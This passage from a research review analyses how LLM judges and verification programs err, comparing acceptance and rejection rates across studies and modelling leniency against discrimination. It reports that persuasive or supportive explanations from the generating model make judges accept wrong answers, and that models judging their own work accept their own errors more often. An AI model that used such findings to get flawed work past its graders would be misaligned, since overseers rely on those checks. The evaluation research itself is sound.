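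Laddha and colleagues don't report a TPR or TNR, and the share of mistakes that are acceptances depends on how many answers were wrong. Suppose a judge is 89.5% accurate and 62.5% of its mistakes are acceptances. If half the answers it graded were right, its TPR would be 92% and its TNR 87%. If three-quarters were right, the rates would be 95% and 74%. In both cases the judge leans toward acceptance, but much less than the judges of student feedback do.

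Even that modest lean toward acceptance may come partly from wrong labels. The best judges all scored between 79% and 80% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending to a passage, and about 88% on the ARC science questions, even though they could see the right option. Laddha and colleagues attribute the low HellaSwag scores to the common sense the task demands, but wrong labels are another possible explanation. A script produced the labels, and it marks an answer as incorrect whenever it fails to find a final choice in the text. If such an answer was right and the judge accepted it, the results would show a wrongful acceptance.

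*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) examines a commercial agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. A built-in judge scored test conversations with the agent, and an automatic check marked which conversations had failed. People then read the transcripts. In one batch they found nine recurring problems, and the check had caught two of them (22%, 95% interval 6% to 55%). In a batch of 100 conversations they confirmed 23 defects, none of which the check had caught.

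These figures mostly describe the software around the judge, even though they look like a very low TNR. The automatic check didn't use the judge's scores and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. The judge wrote 125 notes about suspected bugs over 220 conversations, but the check passed every conversation. The judge's scoring form was also too narrow. None of its three categories covered mistakes in the shopping cart or in confirming an order, so 113 of the 114 notes about such mistakes ended up under "brand voice".

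If each note counted as a rejection, the judge might have the opposite problem and be too strict. It suspected a bug in 57% of the conversations, while two people who separately reviewed a sample of 80 without seeing its output found defects in 15 (19%) and 9 (11%). Zhang and colleagues didn't measure how often the judge flagged sound conversations, so its TPR can't be calculated.

### Judges that reject too much

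*Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) provides a clearer case of strictness. The researchers tested models on questions that people had sent to South Korea's fire agency about fire-safety regulations, with the officials' replies as reference answers and GPT-4o as the judge. To check the judge, two of the researchers graded GPT-4o's own answers by hand, and their grades agreed closely with each other. The table gives the results as shares of all the answers checked.

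| | People: correct | People: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| Judge: incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% |

Out of every 100 answers, the judge accepted 61.2 of the 72.0 correct ones, a TPR of 85%, and rejected 27.1 of the 28.0 incorrect ones, a TNR of 97%. Its J is 0.82, more than twice that of Gemini 2.5 Pro on student feedback. Its estimated pass rate was 62.1%, about ten points below the true rate of 72.0%. The judge erred toward rejection even though it was grading answers from the same model.

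The instructions explain some of this, because they required answers to be both factually correct and "sufficiently comprehensive" compared with the official reply. Chae and colleagues found that the judge marked down some correct answers for leaving out details. It also rejected answers that were more specific than a short official reply, because it treated that reply as the complete standard.

*VerifierBench*, published in October 2026, found a lean toward rejection in all 19 models it compared, but it tested programs the models wrote to check solutions, rather than the models' own verdicts. Each model was given a task and wrote its program without seeing the solutions that the program would later check. The 222 tasks included calling the right software functions, changing customer records and fixing bugs. The researchers ran the programs on 1,566 valid solutions and 3,427 invalid ones,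 including deliberate attempts to fool the check.

Depending on the model, the programs accepted between 21.1% and 70.2% of correct answers and rejected between 79.2% and 96.3% of incorrect ones. GPT-6 Astra had the best overall score, accepting 67.4% of correct answers and rejecting 94.6% of incorrect ones. The lean toward rejection also appeared in 17 further tests that paired models with other agent software.

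In one banking task, for example, a program by GPT-6 Astra listed the operations a solution could use but left out a permitted one, looking up a customer's past disputes. All nine valid solutions included that look-up, so the program rejected them all. GPT-6 Astra had tested the program on a solution of its own, but that solution didn't include the look-up, and the program never accepted it.

Programs that reject every solution to their task, valid or invalid, account for most of the low TPRs. In the records of nine models, these programs produced 88–96% of the wrongful rejections. The researchers also generated a separate set of programs with GPT-6 Astra under four settings. In each setting, 68 to 75 of the 222 programs rejected everything, and these produced 93–96% of the wrongful rejections.

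The remaining programs therefore wrongly rejected only about 3% of the valid solutions. If the main results contained a similar share of programs that rejected everything, the rest failed to reject about 8% of the invalid solutions, so GPT-6 Astra's working programs may have leaned slightly toward acceptance. The low TPR comes more from a large minority of unusable programs than from general strictness.

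### What separates the cases

The table sets the main results side by side. *SLMJury* and *Catching One in Five* are absent because neither provides both rates.

| Study and judge | Material | Reference answer | TPR | TNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues, most judges | Feedback on student programs | No | Above 96% | Below 25% |
| Jain and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Feedback on student programs | No | 83.8% | 53.5% |
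| *OSReward*, GPT-4o | Runs by computer-use agents | No | 96.8% | 69.0% |
| *OSReward*, Claude Opus 4.8 | Runs by computer-use agents | No | 91.1% | 88.9% |
| Chae and colleagues, GPT-4o | Answers on fire-safety rules | Yes | 85.0% | 96.8% |
| *VerifierBench*, programs by GPT-6 Astra | Solutions to agent tasks | No | 67.4% | 94.6% |

GPT-4o was a judge in three of these studies, with widely different results. It rejected 97% of the wrong answers about fire-safety rules and 69% of the failed computer runs. In the study of student feedback, no judge, including GPT-4o, had a TNR above 53.5%. Its lean toward acceptance therefore can't be a fixed property of the model, but the studies differ in too many ways for this comparison to isolate a cause.

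Reference answers are one plausible factor. They make wrong answers easier to catch, because the judge only has to notice a mismatch. But a judge may also reject right answers that differ from the reference, especially long ones that give more or less detail. Both effects fit the fire-safety results.

The judges in *SLMJury* leaned toward acceptance even with references, but this result may still fit this account because the questions have short final answers, such as a number or an option letter. A right answer of that kind nearly always matches the reference, so judges have little reason to reject it by mistake. Most of the remaining errors would then be acceptances, some of which may be due to faulty labels.

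A checking program usually accepts a solution only if it passes every check, so one mistaken requirement is enough to make it reject all valid solutions. Some programs also reject a solution when they hit an internal error. A judge that overlooks a flaw in an answer, by contrast, tends to accept it. The same model could therefore write programs that reject too many solutions but accept too many when it judges them directly. *VerifierBench* did not collect direct verdicts from its models on the same solutions, so this remains untested.

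Partly correct answers may matter as much as either of these. The experts counted student feedback as invalid when it combined a sound diagnosis with a failed fix. A few judges in that study returned "partially valid", which was not one of the allowed labels. In *OSReward*, an unfinished task counted as a failure even if the agent had completed most of it. The people who graded the fire-safety answers, however, accepted some that left out details. A judge that applied the same moderate standard in all three studies would look lenient in the first two and strict in the third.

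*SLMJury* offers some direct evidence that the standard matters. Laddha and colleagues changed the judges' instructions but kept the questions and answers the same. When they told Llama-3.1-8B to be lenient, give partial credit and overlook minor errors, its accuracy fell from 86.8% to 76.6%, and it began to accept wrong answers with plausible reasoning. When they told Phi-4-mini to be strict and let it reason at length, its accuracy fell from 87.6% to 75.7% because it rejected right answers. The instructions had little effect on stronger judges. Qwen3-14B, giving one-word verdicts, stayed within 0.2 points of its usual accuracy under all six sets of instructions.

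Newer judges also seem to have a smaller gap between TPR and TNR. In *OSReward*, the TNR of Google's Flash models rose from 74.0% for Gemini 2.5 to 79.8% for Gemini 3 and 81.8% for Gemini 3.5, while their TPR stayed near 96%. The gap is 28 points for GPT-4o and four for GPT-5.5. It is hard to say whether this trend has continued, because none of these studies reports a TPR and TNR for direct verdicts by a model released in late 2026. GPT-6 Astra appears only in *VerifierBench*, where it wrote checking programs.

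## Is the judge too lenient, or unable to tell right answers from wrong ones?

A judge that accepts 75 of 100 wrong answers may be too lenient, rating many of them as doubtful but accepting them anyway. Or it may be unable to tell them from right answers, or have both faults. Developers need to know which fault they have because the remedies differ. They can make a lenient judge stricter by changing its instructions or raising the score an answer needs to pass. If the judge can't tell right answers from wrong ones, making it stricter causes it to reject both alike. It then needs to be more capable or have more information, such as a reference answer.

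The TNR alone can't distinguish a judge that is too lenient from one that can't tell right answers from wrong ones. Adding the TPR makes this possible, but only with an assumption about how the judge reaches its verdicts. Researchers have used two assumptions, which give quite different results for the same judge.

### Two distributions and a threshold

The better-known approach is signal detection theory, which comes from research on how people perceive faint sounds and lights. Hill and Windmann (2014) use it to describe memory tests in *Examining Event-Related Potential (ERP) Correlates of Decision Bias in Recognition Memory Judgments*. People study a list of words, then see those words mixed with new ones and say which are old. Studied words feel more familiar on average, but some new words feel more familiar than some studied ones. People answer "old" whenever a word's familiarity exceeds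 some threshold.

For a judge, apparent correctness takes the place of familiarity. If all the answers are placed on a line according to how correct they look to the judge, the wrong answers are assumed to form a bell curve, and the right answers another of the same width further along. The judge accepts every answer beyond a cut-off. Discriminability, d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. The decision threshold, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the centres. A negative c means the judge is lenient.

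Both follow from the two rates:

d′ = z(TPR) − z(1 − TNR)

c = −½ × [z(TPR) + z(1 − TNR)]

Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left, so z(50%) is 0, z(75%) is 0.67 and z(96%) is 1.75. The first term, z(TPR), is how far the threshold lies below the centre of the right answers. The second, z(1 − TNR), is how far it lies below the centre of the wrong answers. Subtracting the second from the first gives the distance between the centres.

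The illustrative judge has a TPR of 96% and a TNR of 25%, so it accepts 75% of wrong answers. Its threshold lies 1.75 standard deviations below the centre of the right answers and 0.67 below the centre of the wrong ones, so the judge rejects only answers that look a good deal worse than a typical wrong answer. These distances give a d′ of about 1.08 and a c of about −1.21.

If the judge's threshold were moved to the midpoint and nothing else changed, it would be correct on about 70.5% of right answers and the same share of wrong ones. Its Youden's J would rise from 0.21 to 0.41, so a ten-point difference between two generators would appear as 4.1 points instead of 2.1. On this account, the judge is much too lenient, but it is also mediocre at telling right answers from wrong ones, since it would still be wrong on about three answers in ten at the midpoint.

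The TPR makes a large difference to this diagnosis. The table shows three judges with the same TNR.

| TPR | TNR | d′ | c | Both rates at a neutral threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 25% | 0 | −0.67 | 50% |
| 96% | 25% | 1.08 | −1.21 | 70.5% |
| 99.9% | 25% | 2.42 | −1.88 | 89% |

The judge in the top row accepts three-quarters of right answers and three-quarters of wrong ones, and no threshold would help it. The judge in the bottom row tells right answers from wrong ones well and mainly needs a higher threshold for acceptance.

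When the TPR is near 100%, a small error in it changes d′ substantially. For example, raising the TPR from 96% to 99% raises d′ from 1.08 to 1.65. With 900 right answers and 100 wrong ones, the 95% margin of error for the illustrative judge would be about ±0.31 on d′ and ±0.15 on c.

### A judge that guesses

The leniency model in *Judging the Judges* assumes no such line. The judge assesses a share P<sub>c</sub> of the answers correctly and guesses on the rest, accepting a share P<sub>+</sub> of those. Adding the model's equations for the two rates removes P<sub>+</sub> and leaves TPR + TNR = 1 + P<sub>c</sub>. Therefore

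P<sub>c</sub> = TPR + TNR − 1 = J

The judge accepts a wrong answer only when it guesses and the guess is "correct", so 1 − TNR = (1 − P<sub>c</sub>) × P<sub>+</sub>. Since 1 − TNR is the same as TPR − J, this gives

P<sub>+</sub> = (TPR − J) ÷ (1 − J)

For the illustrative judge, P<sub>c</sub> is 0.21 and P<sub>+</sub> is 0.75 ÷ 0.79, or 0.95, so it assesses about a fifth of the answers and accepts 95% of the rest without assessing them. If the true pass rate equals P<sub>+</sub> (94.9%), the judge's measured pass rate is exactly right, because its guesses accept the same share of answers as are correct.

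Memory researchers have long used the formulas for P<sub>c</sub> and P<sub>+</sub> in the two-high-threshold model, which Hill and Windmann describe. In this model, a person either recognises a word's status or guesses, and the formula for recognition is that for P<sub>c</sub> and the formula for guessing is that for P<sub>+</sub>. Some memory studies favour this model, others favour signal detection theory, and a few find that the two agree.

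*Judging the Judges* reports P<sub>+</sub> and P<sub>c</sub> for 11 judges that compared trivia answers with reference answers. For ten of them, P<sub>+</sub> is between 0.69 and 0.99, which the paper interprets as a tendency to accept answers when in doubt. A judge with a high P<sub>+</sub> can still have a high TNR. Llama-3-70B has a P<sub>+</sub> of 0.90, but its P<sub>c</sub> is 0.87, so it guesses on only 13% of answers and rejects about 88% of the wrong ones.

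The exception is JudgeLM-7B, with a P<sub>+</sub> of 0.19, but that figure is doubtful. A judge with that P<sub>+</sub> should understate every pass rate above 19%. Each of the nine models it graded answered correctly at least 56% of the time, yet it overstated the pass rates of eight.

### Why the two models disagree

In the leniency model, a neutral judge says "correct" on half of its guesses. If the illustrative judge did that, it would accurately classify 0.21 + 0.79 × 0.5, or 60.5%, of right answers and the same share of wrong ones. Under signal detection theory, the figure is 70.5%. The table shows each model's predicted TPR if the judge became strict enough to reach a given TNR.

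| TNR | TPR, signal detection theory | TPR, leniency model |
|---|---|---|
| 25% (now) | 96% | 96% |
| 50% | 86% | 71% |
| 75% | 66% | 46% |
| 90% | 42% | 31% |

The predictions differ because the two models treat doubtful answers differently. In signal detection theory, raising a low threshold first removes the accepted answers that look worst, and a larger share of these are wrong than of accepted answers overall. In the leniency model, the judge has no information about the answers it guesses on, so a stricter judge rejects more of them at random, and J stays at 0.21 however strict the judge becomes.

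On student feedback, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a J of 0.37, well above the illustrative judge's 0.21. Under the leniency model, Gemini is the more discerning judge because it assesses 37% of answers rather than 21%. Under signal detection theory, however, the two judges have almost the same d′ (1.07 for Gemini and 1.08 for the illustrative judge) and differ only in their thresholds (−0.45 and −1.21). Gemini's higher J may therefore reflect only greater strictness, rather than a better ability to tell right feedback from wrong.

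One pair of rates can't distinguish the two models, because both fit it exactly. A test needs verdicts from the same judge at several thresholds, on both right and wrong answers. At a TNR of 50%, for instance, the two models' predictions for the illustrative judge's TPR differ by 15 percentage points, and a few hundred answers of each kind would be enough to show which prediction is closer.

The simplest way to get several thresholds is to ask for a score instead of a verdict and then try different cut-offs. *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (2026), a study of judges that review an AI agent's work before the agent acts, has them estimate the probability of an error from 0 to 100. It then calculates two quantities:

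- AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen bad item gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen good one, with ties counting as half.
- J*, the highest J at any cut-off.

If J is low at the usual threshold but J* is high, the problem is the threshold. If J* is also low, the judge isn't reliably ranking correct answers above incorrect ones. For the illustrative judge, J* would be 0.41 under signal detection theory and 0.21 under the leniency model.

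Scores are often too coarse for a different cut-off to help much. *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of tools that check citations, found that the tools' confidence scores clustered at a few values. For seven of eight tools, choosing the best cut-off instead of 0.5 improved F1 by less than 0.35 points. In the study by Cai and colleagues, which used four labels, the effect of a stricter cut-off depended on the judge. GPT-5.4 mini called 53.1% of wrong answers "probably correct", so accepting only "definitely correct" would raise its TNR from 17.7% to 70.8%. The same rule would raise Gemini 3.1 Pro's TNR by only one point, from 61.5% to 62.5%, because it hardly ever used the middle labels. Cai and colleagues report label shares only for wrong answers, so it isn't clear how many right answers GPT-5.4 mini would reject under this rule.

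The assumption that the two bell curves have the same width may also be wrong. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) tested three small language models on factual questions and used the probability each assigned to its own answer as the measure of apparent correctness. If the curves are equally wide, plotting z(TPR) against z(1 − TNR) over many cut-offs should give a line with a slope of 1. The slopes were below 1 in all 42 conditions, and some were close to 0.5, so apparent correctness varied more among right answers than among wrong ones.

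Cacioli's models weren't judging other models' answers, but the same inequality would matter in a judge. If the slope were 0.6, a neutral threshold would give the illustrative judge about 80% accuracy on both correct and incorrect answers. The d′ calculated with the simple formula would then rise from 1.08 to 1.68, although only the threshold had moved. Depending on the assumptions, the same judge could reach 60%, 70% or 80% on both kinds of answer with a neutral threshold.

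### The same answers with different explanations

Researchers can change a judge's working conditions and measure which of the two quantities changes. Cai and colleagues did this in October 2026 with a benchmark called JUPE. Its main set contains 180 questions about images, including medical images, charts and pictures that tend to make models report things that aren't there. GPT-5.4 mini answered all of them, getting 84 right and 96 wrong. Fourteen judges that can process images then assessed the answers without seeing a reference answer.

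Only the explanation changed between conditions, while the image, question and answer stayed the same. In one condition, the answer came with no explanation. In the "plain" condition, GPT-5.4 mini wrote a justification of 80 to 100 words for the answer it had already given. In the "reasoning" condition, the judge saw the reasoning the model had produced along with its answer. In the "persuasive" condition, the model rewrote that reasoning using one of 41 persuasion techniques, from expert endorsement to threats.

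There were also two controls. The "empty" explanation was a generic passage about examining the image carefully and considering all relevant factors. The "mismatched" explanation was reasoning about a different question from the same field.

| Explanation | TPR | TNR | Change in c | Change in d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 42.4% | | |
| Plain | 87.4% | 29.7% | −0.39 | +0.04 |
| Reasoning | 88.3% | 28.6% | −0.45 | +0.09 |
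| Persuasive | 87.4% | 29.9% | −0.39 | +0.06 |
| Empty | 74.9% | 45.5% | +0.08 | +0.02 |
| Mismatched | 46.0% | 74.5% | +0.95 | +0.05 |

Plain explanations cut the rejection rate from 42.4% to 29.7% for wrong answers and from 23.3% to 12.6% for right answers. The two changes nearly cancelled out in overall accuracy, which fell from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7% with the three supportive kinds of explanation.

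The threshold moved toward acceptance in 12 of the 14 judges. Discriminability rose in about half of the judges and fell in the rest, and the average didn't clearly change. Deliberate persuasion was no more effective than a plain justification.

Judges reversed even confident rejections when they saw a supportive explanation. Of the wrong answers they had labelled "definitely incorrect" without an explanation, they accepted 36–39% with a supportive one, and labelled 23% "definitely correct". With an empty explanation they accepted only 10%. The empty explanation moved the threshold slightly toward rejection, and the mismatched one moved it sharply in that direction for all 14 judges. These results make it unlikely that extra text alone causes the leniency. The explanation apparently has to support the particular answer to make a judge more lenient.

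The leniency model leads to the same conclusion about plain explanations. The average rates imply that P<sub>c</sub> barely changed, from 0.19 to 0.17, while P<sub>+</sub> rose from 0.71 to 0.85. Treating the six conditions as six thresholds doesn't let us distinguish between the models, because these judges are so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones that the two models predict almost the same rates. Both fit the averages to within about two points.

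Even without explanations, the judges were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their average rates correspond to a d′ of about 0.54, so with a neutral threshold they would judge about 61% of each kind of answer correctly. When they had to answer the questions themselves, they were right 52.1% of the time on average. Adding plausible explanations lowered the TNR by 13 points, but it was already low without them. A stricter threshold would mostly replace wrongly accepted answers with wrongly rejected ones.

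Cai and colleagues therefore also tested 70 easier questions that at most one of their screening models had answered incorrectly. GPT-5.4 mini wrote deliberately wrong answers to these. The judges answered 93.2% of the questions correctly themselves and rejected 84% of the wrong answers when there was no explanation. Adding persuasive explanations lowered the rejection rate to about 77%, with declines in 11 of the 14 judges. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered every question correctly, but its rejection rate still fell by 6.2 points. So judges can be misled about questions they are able to answer. We can't tell whether the explanations changed the judges' threshold or their discrimination, because the test contained no right answers.

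Two judges on the main set didn't become more lenient. Gemini 3.1 Pro's threshold moved slightly toward rejection, by 0.11 to 0.12, whether the explanation was supportive or empty, so the explanation's content seems to have had little effect on it. GPT-5.6 Luna's threshold also hardly moved, but a plain explanation raised its d′ by 0.50 and its TNR from 28.1% to 38.5%. An empty explanation raised its d′ by 0.29, so the content of the explanation may not be the cause of much of that gain. On a separate set of questions about objects in photographs, plain explanations lowered Luna's TNR from 75.0% to 70.8%.

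The open-source judges' TNR fell by about 20 points on average, while TNR for four of the six commercial judges fell by 4 to 13 points. Cai and colleagues ran each commercial judge at its lowest available reasoning setting, so explanations might affect the same models less, or more, when they reason at length.

### How to read a change in c

A judge's c can fall even if its threshold for accepting an answer hasn't changed. Hill and Windmann point out that in memory tests, making all the words more familiar has the same effect on the rates as lowering the threshold. Similarly, an explanation could make every answer look more correct to a judge without changing its threshold. Raising the threshold would offset either change, but we can't tell from the rates which one occurred.

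Harder material can also lower c. GPT-4o's rates on all the agent runs in *OSReward* give a d′ of 2.35 and a c of −0.68. On the hard runs, with the same judge and instructions, d′ drops to 0.38 and c to −1.13. A fixed threshold would produce this result if the hard failures looked more like successes. Making GPT-4o stricter would not be enough, because on those runs it mostly lost the ability to tell successes from failures.

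A finding of "no clear change in d′" also leaves room for a real loss of discrimination. Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, explain that the test for d′ is half as sensitive as the test for c. Because c is half the sum of two z values and d′ is their full difference, the same sampling error in the z values produces twice as much error in d′ as in c. In JUPE, the 95% interval for the effect of plain explanations runs from −0.50 to −0.29 for c and from −0.16 to +0.26 for d′. The judges' d′ started near 0.54, so the data are compatible with a loss of more than a quarter of their discrimination.

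Mazaheri and Mazaheri had three models check mathematical solutions from ProcessBench. In some runs, the input included an earlier exchange in which the same model had checked and repaired a solution to another problem. In all 15 combinations of model and wording, the rate of wrongful rejections of correct solutions was 2.8 to 11.5 points lower with this exchange than with an unrelated one of similar length. The threshold moved toward acceptance in all 15, and the change was significant in 13 after correction for multiple tests. No change in d′ was significant after correction. The leniency was probably useful here, because one of the models had been rejecting 69% of correct solutions, and 82% of the 50 wrongful rejections that the researchers read by hand were plainly mistaken.

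Explanations can also make judges stricter. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, gave five judges restaurant recommendations that had to meet several criteria. Each wrong recommendation failed exactly one criterion, and the judge always had a customer review that revealed the failure. The judges saw the recommendation either alone or with one of three increasingly thorough accounts of how the recommending assistant had supposedly checked it. They rejected almost every wrong recommendation regardless of the account, but they rejected more right recommendations as the account became more thorough. In the most affected judge, the share of right recommendations rejected rose from 58% to 96%. The effect was concentrated in the three open-weight models.

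Chen and colleagues describe this as a threshold shift, and the direction of the shift is clear. Their evidence on d′ is less secure because each judge gave only 57 verdicts on wrong recommendations in each condition. With the TNR so close to 100%, one more missed error lowers d′ by about 0.4.

The two experiments with explanations differ in how easily the judge could find the error. In the restaurant tasks, the contradicting evidence was a short piece of text, while in JUPE it was in an image that many judges couldn't interpret reliably. Explanations may make judges more lenient partly because the judges can't check the answer, but the easy questions in JUPE suggest that this isn't the whole reason. The judges could answer nearly all of those questions and still accepted more wrong answers when the explanation was persuasive.

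## What makes a judge accept more wrong answers?

A plausible explanation can make a judge more lenient, and judges of computer-use agents seem to rely heavily on the agent's own account of its work. A judge's accuracy also depends on the difficulty of the problem, the strength of the generator, how closely the generator resembles the judge, and the examples in the judge's prompt. These factors differ in whether they affect accuracy on correct answers, incorrect answers, or both.

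The broadest test of the first two is *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used GPT-4o and 14 open models of 2 to 72 billion parameters as both generators and judges. The problems came from 12 benchmarks in mathematics (2,347 problems), college-level knowledge (1,196) and verbal reasoning (901). Each model attempted each problem 64 times, and the researchers drew eight answers from each set of 64, four right and four wrong where possible. The judges saw no reference answer and wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict.

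### Harder problems lower the TPR

Zhou and colleagues measured a problem's difficulty by how often the models solved it. As problems got harder, the share of correct answers that judges accepted (the TPR) fell steadily in all three subjects, while the share of wrong answers they rejected (the TNR) showed no clear trend.

The proposed explanation is that judges often solve the problem themselves and compare results. On a hard problem, the judge's solution is more likely to be wrong, and a right answer then doesn't match it. In one example, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball back. The chance that the two bags end up with the same contents is 1/3, because two of the six balls Bob can choose from have the colour that Alice moved. The generator correctly answered 1/3. GPT-4o, as the judge, counted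 only one of those six balls as a match, gave the chance as 1/5 (its reasoning would give 1/6), and rejected the answer.

The researchers had GPT-4.1 mini read GPT-4o's verdicts on 5,000 right answers at each level of difficulty to see how often GPT-4o had made a solving mistake of its own when it wrongly rejected an answer. The share of wrongful rejections with such a mistake rose with difficulty, reaching 39.1% on hard problems. Most wrongful rejections therefore had some other cause, or at least no visible mistake of this kind. Even the 39.1% may be too high, because a judge that rejects a right answer for any reason will often write something false to justify it.

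Solving and comparing may also explain why the TNR holds up on hard problems. A judge with a wrong solution still rejects a wrong answer unless both contain the same mistake, which is more likely when there are few possible answers. Suppose a question has three options and both the generator and the judge pick a wrong one at random. They pick the same one half the time, so the judge's TNR is 50%. Its TPR is zero because it never picks the right answer, so its balanced accuracy is 25%. With ten options, the TNR would be 89%. Zhou and colleagues did find balanced accuracy below 50% on hard verbal-reasoning problems, some of which have only three options.

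Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, behaved somewhat differently. In "thinking" mode, the TPR of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B followed the usual pattern, but their TNR also rose as problems got easier. Longer reasoning may help a judge find errors mainly in problems it can already handle.

### Stronger generators lower the TNR

To compare generators fairly, Zhou and colleagues used only problems that every generator had answered wrongly at least once. The Qwen2.5-72B judge rejected 68% of the wrong mathematical answers from Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. In all three subjects and for nearly every judge, the TNR was lower for stronger generators. The TPR was mostly above 70% and rose slightly with stronger generators.

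Labelling errors could explain some of the decline. A strong generator makes few mistakes, so correct answers that the researchers' checks mislabelled could make up a larger share of its "wrong" answers. The researchers used several back-up checks to prevent mislabelling, which alone could hardly produce a TNR as low as 17%.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that weak generators make errors that are easy to see, while strong ones make an early mistake and then reason consistently from it. They illustrate this with a problem about the probability that the sum is even when Paul and Jesse each pick one of the first six primes at random. Two is the only even prime, so the sum is even if both pick 2 or neither does, which happens in 26 of 36 cases.

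- Llama-3.1-8B listed the cases correctly, then added up all of them, including the odd sums, and concluded that the sum is always even. The Qwen2.5-72B judge noticed the contradiction, worked out the right answer and rejected the solution.
- GPT-4o forgot that both could pick 2. It answered 25/36, with no further errors. The same judge called this solution logically sound and accepted it.

The judge had solved the problem correctly when it assessed Llama's answer, so lack of ability doesn't explain why it accepted GPT-4o's. The researchers also had GPT-4.1 mini search 98,782 wrong answers for contradictions, basic mathematical errors and missing final answers. Stronger generators made fewer of these slips. This fits the explanation, but it doesn't show that the slips cause the rejections. A more direct test would compare the TNR on wrong answers with and without slips from the same generator.

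The pattern persisted with the larger Qwen3-235B, and when Qwen2.5-72B was instructed to solve each problem before judging the answer. The two reasoning models also had lower TNRs on stronger generators' answers, although the decline seems to have been smaller.

Across all problems, models that solved more of them were better judges. But a model that can solve the problems isn't necessarily good at judging answers to them. On the easiest mathematical problems, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly all of them, yet their balanced accuracy as judges differed by about ten points.

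Plausible errors also seem to be the hardest to catch when models check citations. In *HALLMARK*, three models detected between 66% and 73% of the fake references that GPT-5.1 had made up, but at least 92% of those designed to fool a checker. GPT-5.1 was one of the three, and it too had the most trouble with the references it had made up.

### Resemblance between judge and generator

Alibaba makes both Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B, so the 17% may partly reflect what the two models have in common. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) studied such relationships with 37 models on nine tasks, including Sudoku, competition mathematics and general knowledge. They separated each judge's verdicts on its own answers from those on answers by its model family and by other families.

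The judges that were better at solving the tasks accepted more wrong answers from themselves and their own families, but slightly fewer from other families. Lu and colleagues measured how similar two models' solutions were by turning them into lists of numbers and comparing those. Judges accepted more of a generator's wrong answers when its solutions were more similar to their own, both within families and between them.

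These results don't fully separate the effect of a judge's resemblance to the generator from the effect of model strength. When a model judges its own answers, a stronger judge is also a stronger generator, and most judges find the errors of stronger generators harder to catch. The similarity measure also reflects accuracy, since two accurate models will write similar solutions partly because both are right.

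In *Verification Mirage*, six models answered questions about medical images, and each then judged the wrong answers of all six without knowing which model had written them, giving 122,364 verdicts. After adjusting for how lenient each judge was in general and how easy each model's errors were to accept, a judge's odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher if the answer was its own. A judge that accepts 60% of comparable errors by other models would therefore accept between 78% and 93% of its own.

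In a smaller test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the judges accepted their own right answers about 10 points more often than other models' right answers, and their own wrong answers about 18 points more often than other models' wrong answers. Judging its own work therefore raises a model's TPR and lowers its TNR. The effect is larger on wrong answers largely because of one model, Gemma-4. Without it, the difference between the two effects would shrink from 7 points to about 3.

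Shared mistakes probably explain much of this. When the six models answered questions again without seeing their earlier wrong answers, they were right only 8% of the time and gave the same or a compatible wrong answer 76% of the time. A judge that solves the question itself and compares answers would accept most of those errors. Lu and colleagues suggest that strong models gain so little from checking themselves partly because they already check while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for two older model families. If these phrases reflect real checking, the model has already missed the errors left in its final answers.

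Different models share mistakes as well. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of 71 models. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. Agreement was higher between models from the same company and between more accurate models, whichever company made them.

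Shared errors can greatly increase the share of wrong answers a judge accepts. Suppose a judge solves each question itself, accepts only answers that match its own, and misses 70% of the questions the generator misses. If both gave the same wrong answer to a third of the questions they both missed, the judge would accept 23% of the generator's wrong answers, for a TNR of 77%. If they did so 60% of the time, its TNR would be 58%. The greater overlap between accurate models' errors may also partly explain why strong judges accept strong generators' errors.

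### Examples in the prompt

Developers often give a judge a few worked examples, each pairing an answer with its correct verdict. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, tested whether the mix of verdicts in these examples matters. Their judge, Llama-3.1-8B, compared a video model's answers with reference answers on the benchmarks NExT-QA and MSVD-QA. It saw four examples, each marked "yes" (accept) or "no" (reject).

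With three "yes" examples and one "no" example, the judge's acceptance rate was 26.8 percentage points higher on NExT-QA and 15.6 points higher on MSVD-QA than its average with the other three sets of examples. Using one "yes" example and three "no" examples had little effect.

The generator also saw the examples, which may have changed some of its answers. To rule this out, Ahmad and colleagues checked 200 answers from each benchmark, all of which were identical under every set of examples. Two people labelled them, and another language model settled their disagreements. The error counts in this sample give the following rates.

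| Verdicts in the examples | NExT-QA TPR | NExT-QA TNR | MSVD-QA TPR | MSVD-QA TNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 yes, 3 no | 73% | 62% | 76% | 58% |
| 2 yes, 2 no (first set) | 63% | 54% | 69% | 52% |
| 2 yes, 2 no (second set) | 68% | 62% | 79% | 56% |
| 3 yes, 1 no | 94% | 24% | 90% | 29% |

The mostly-"yes" examples raised the TPR and lowered the TNR, so the judge's threshold moved toward acceptance. Its d′, which measures how well it tells correct answers from incorrect ones, didn't clearly change. The d′ was 0.84 on NExT-QA and 0.71 on MSVD-QA, within the range of 0.43 to 0.95 for the other sets.

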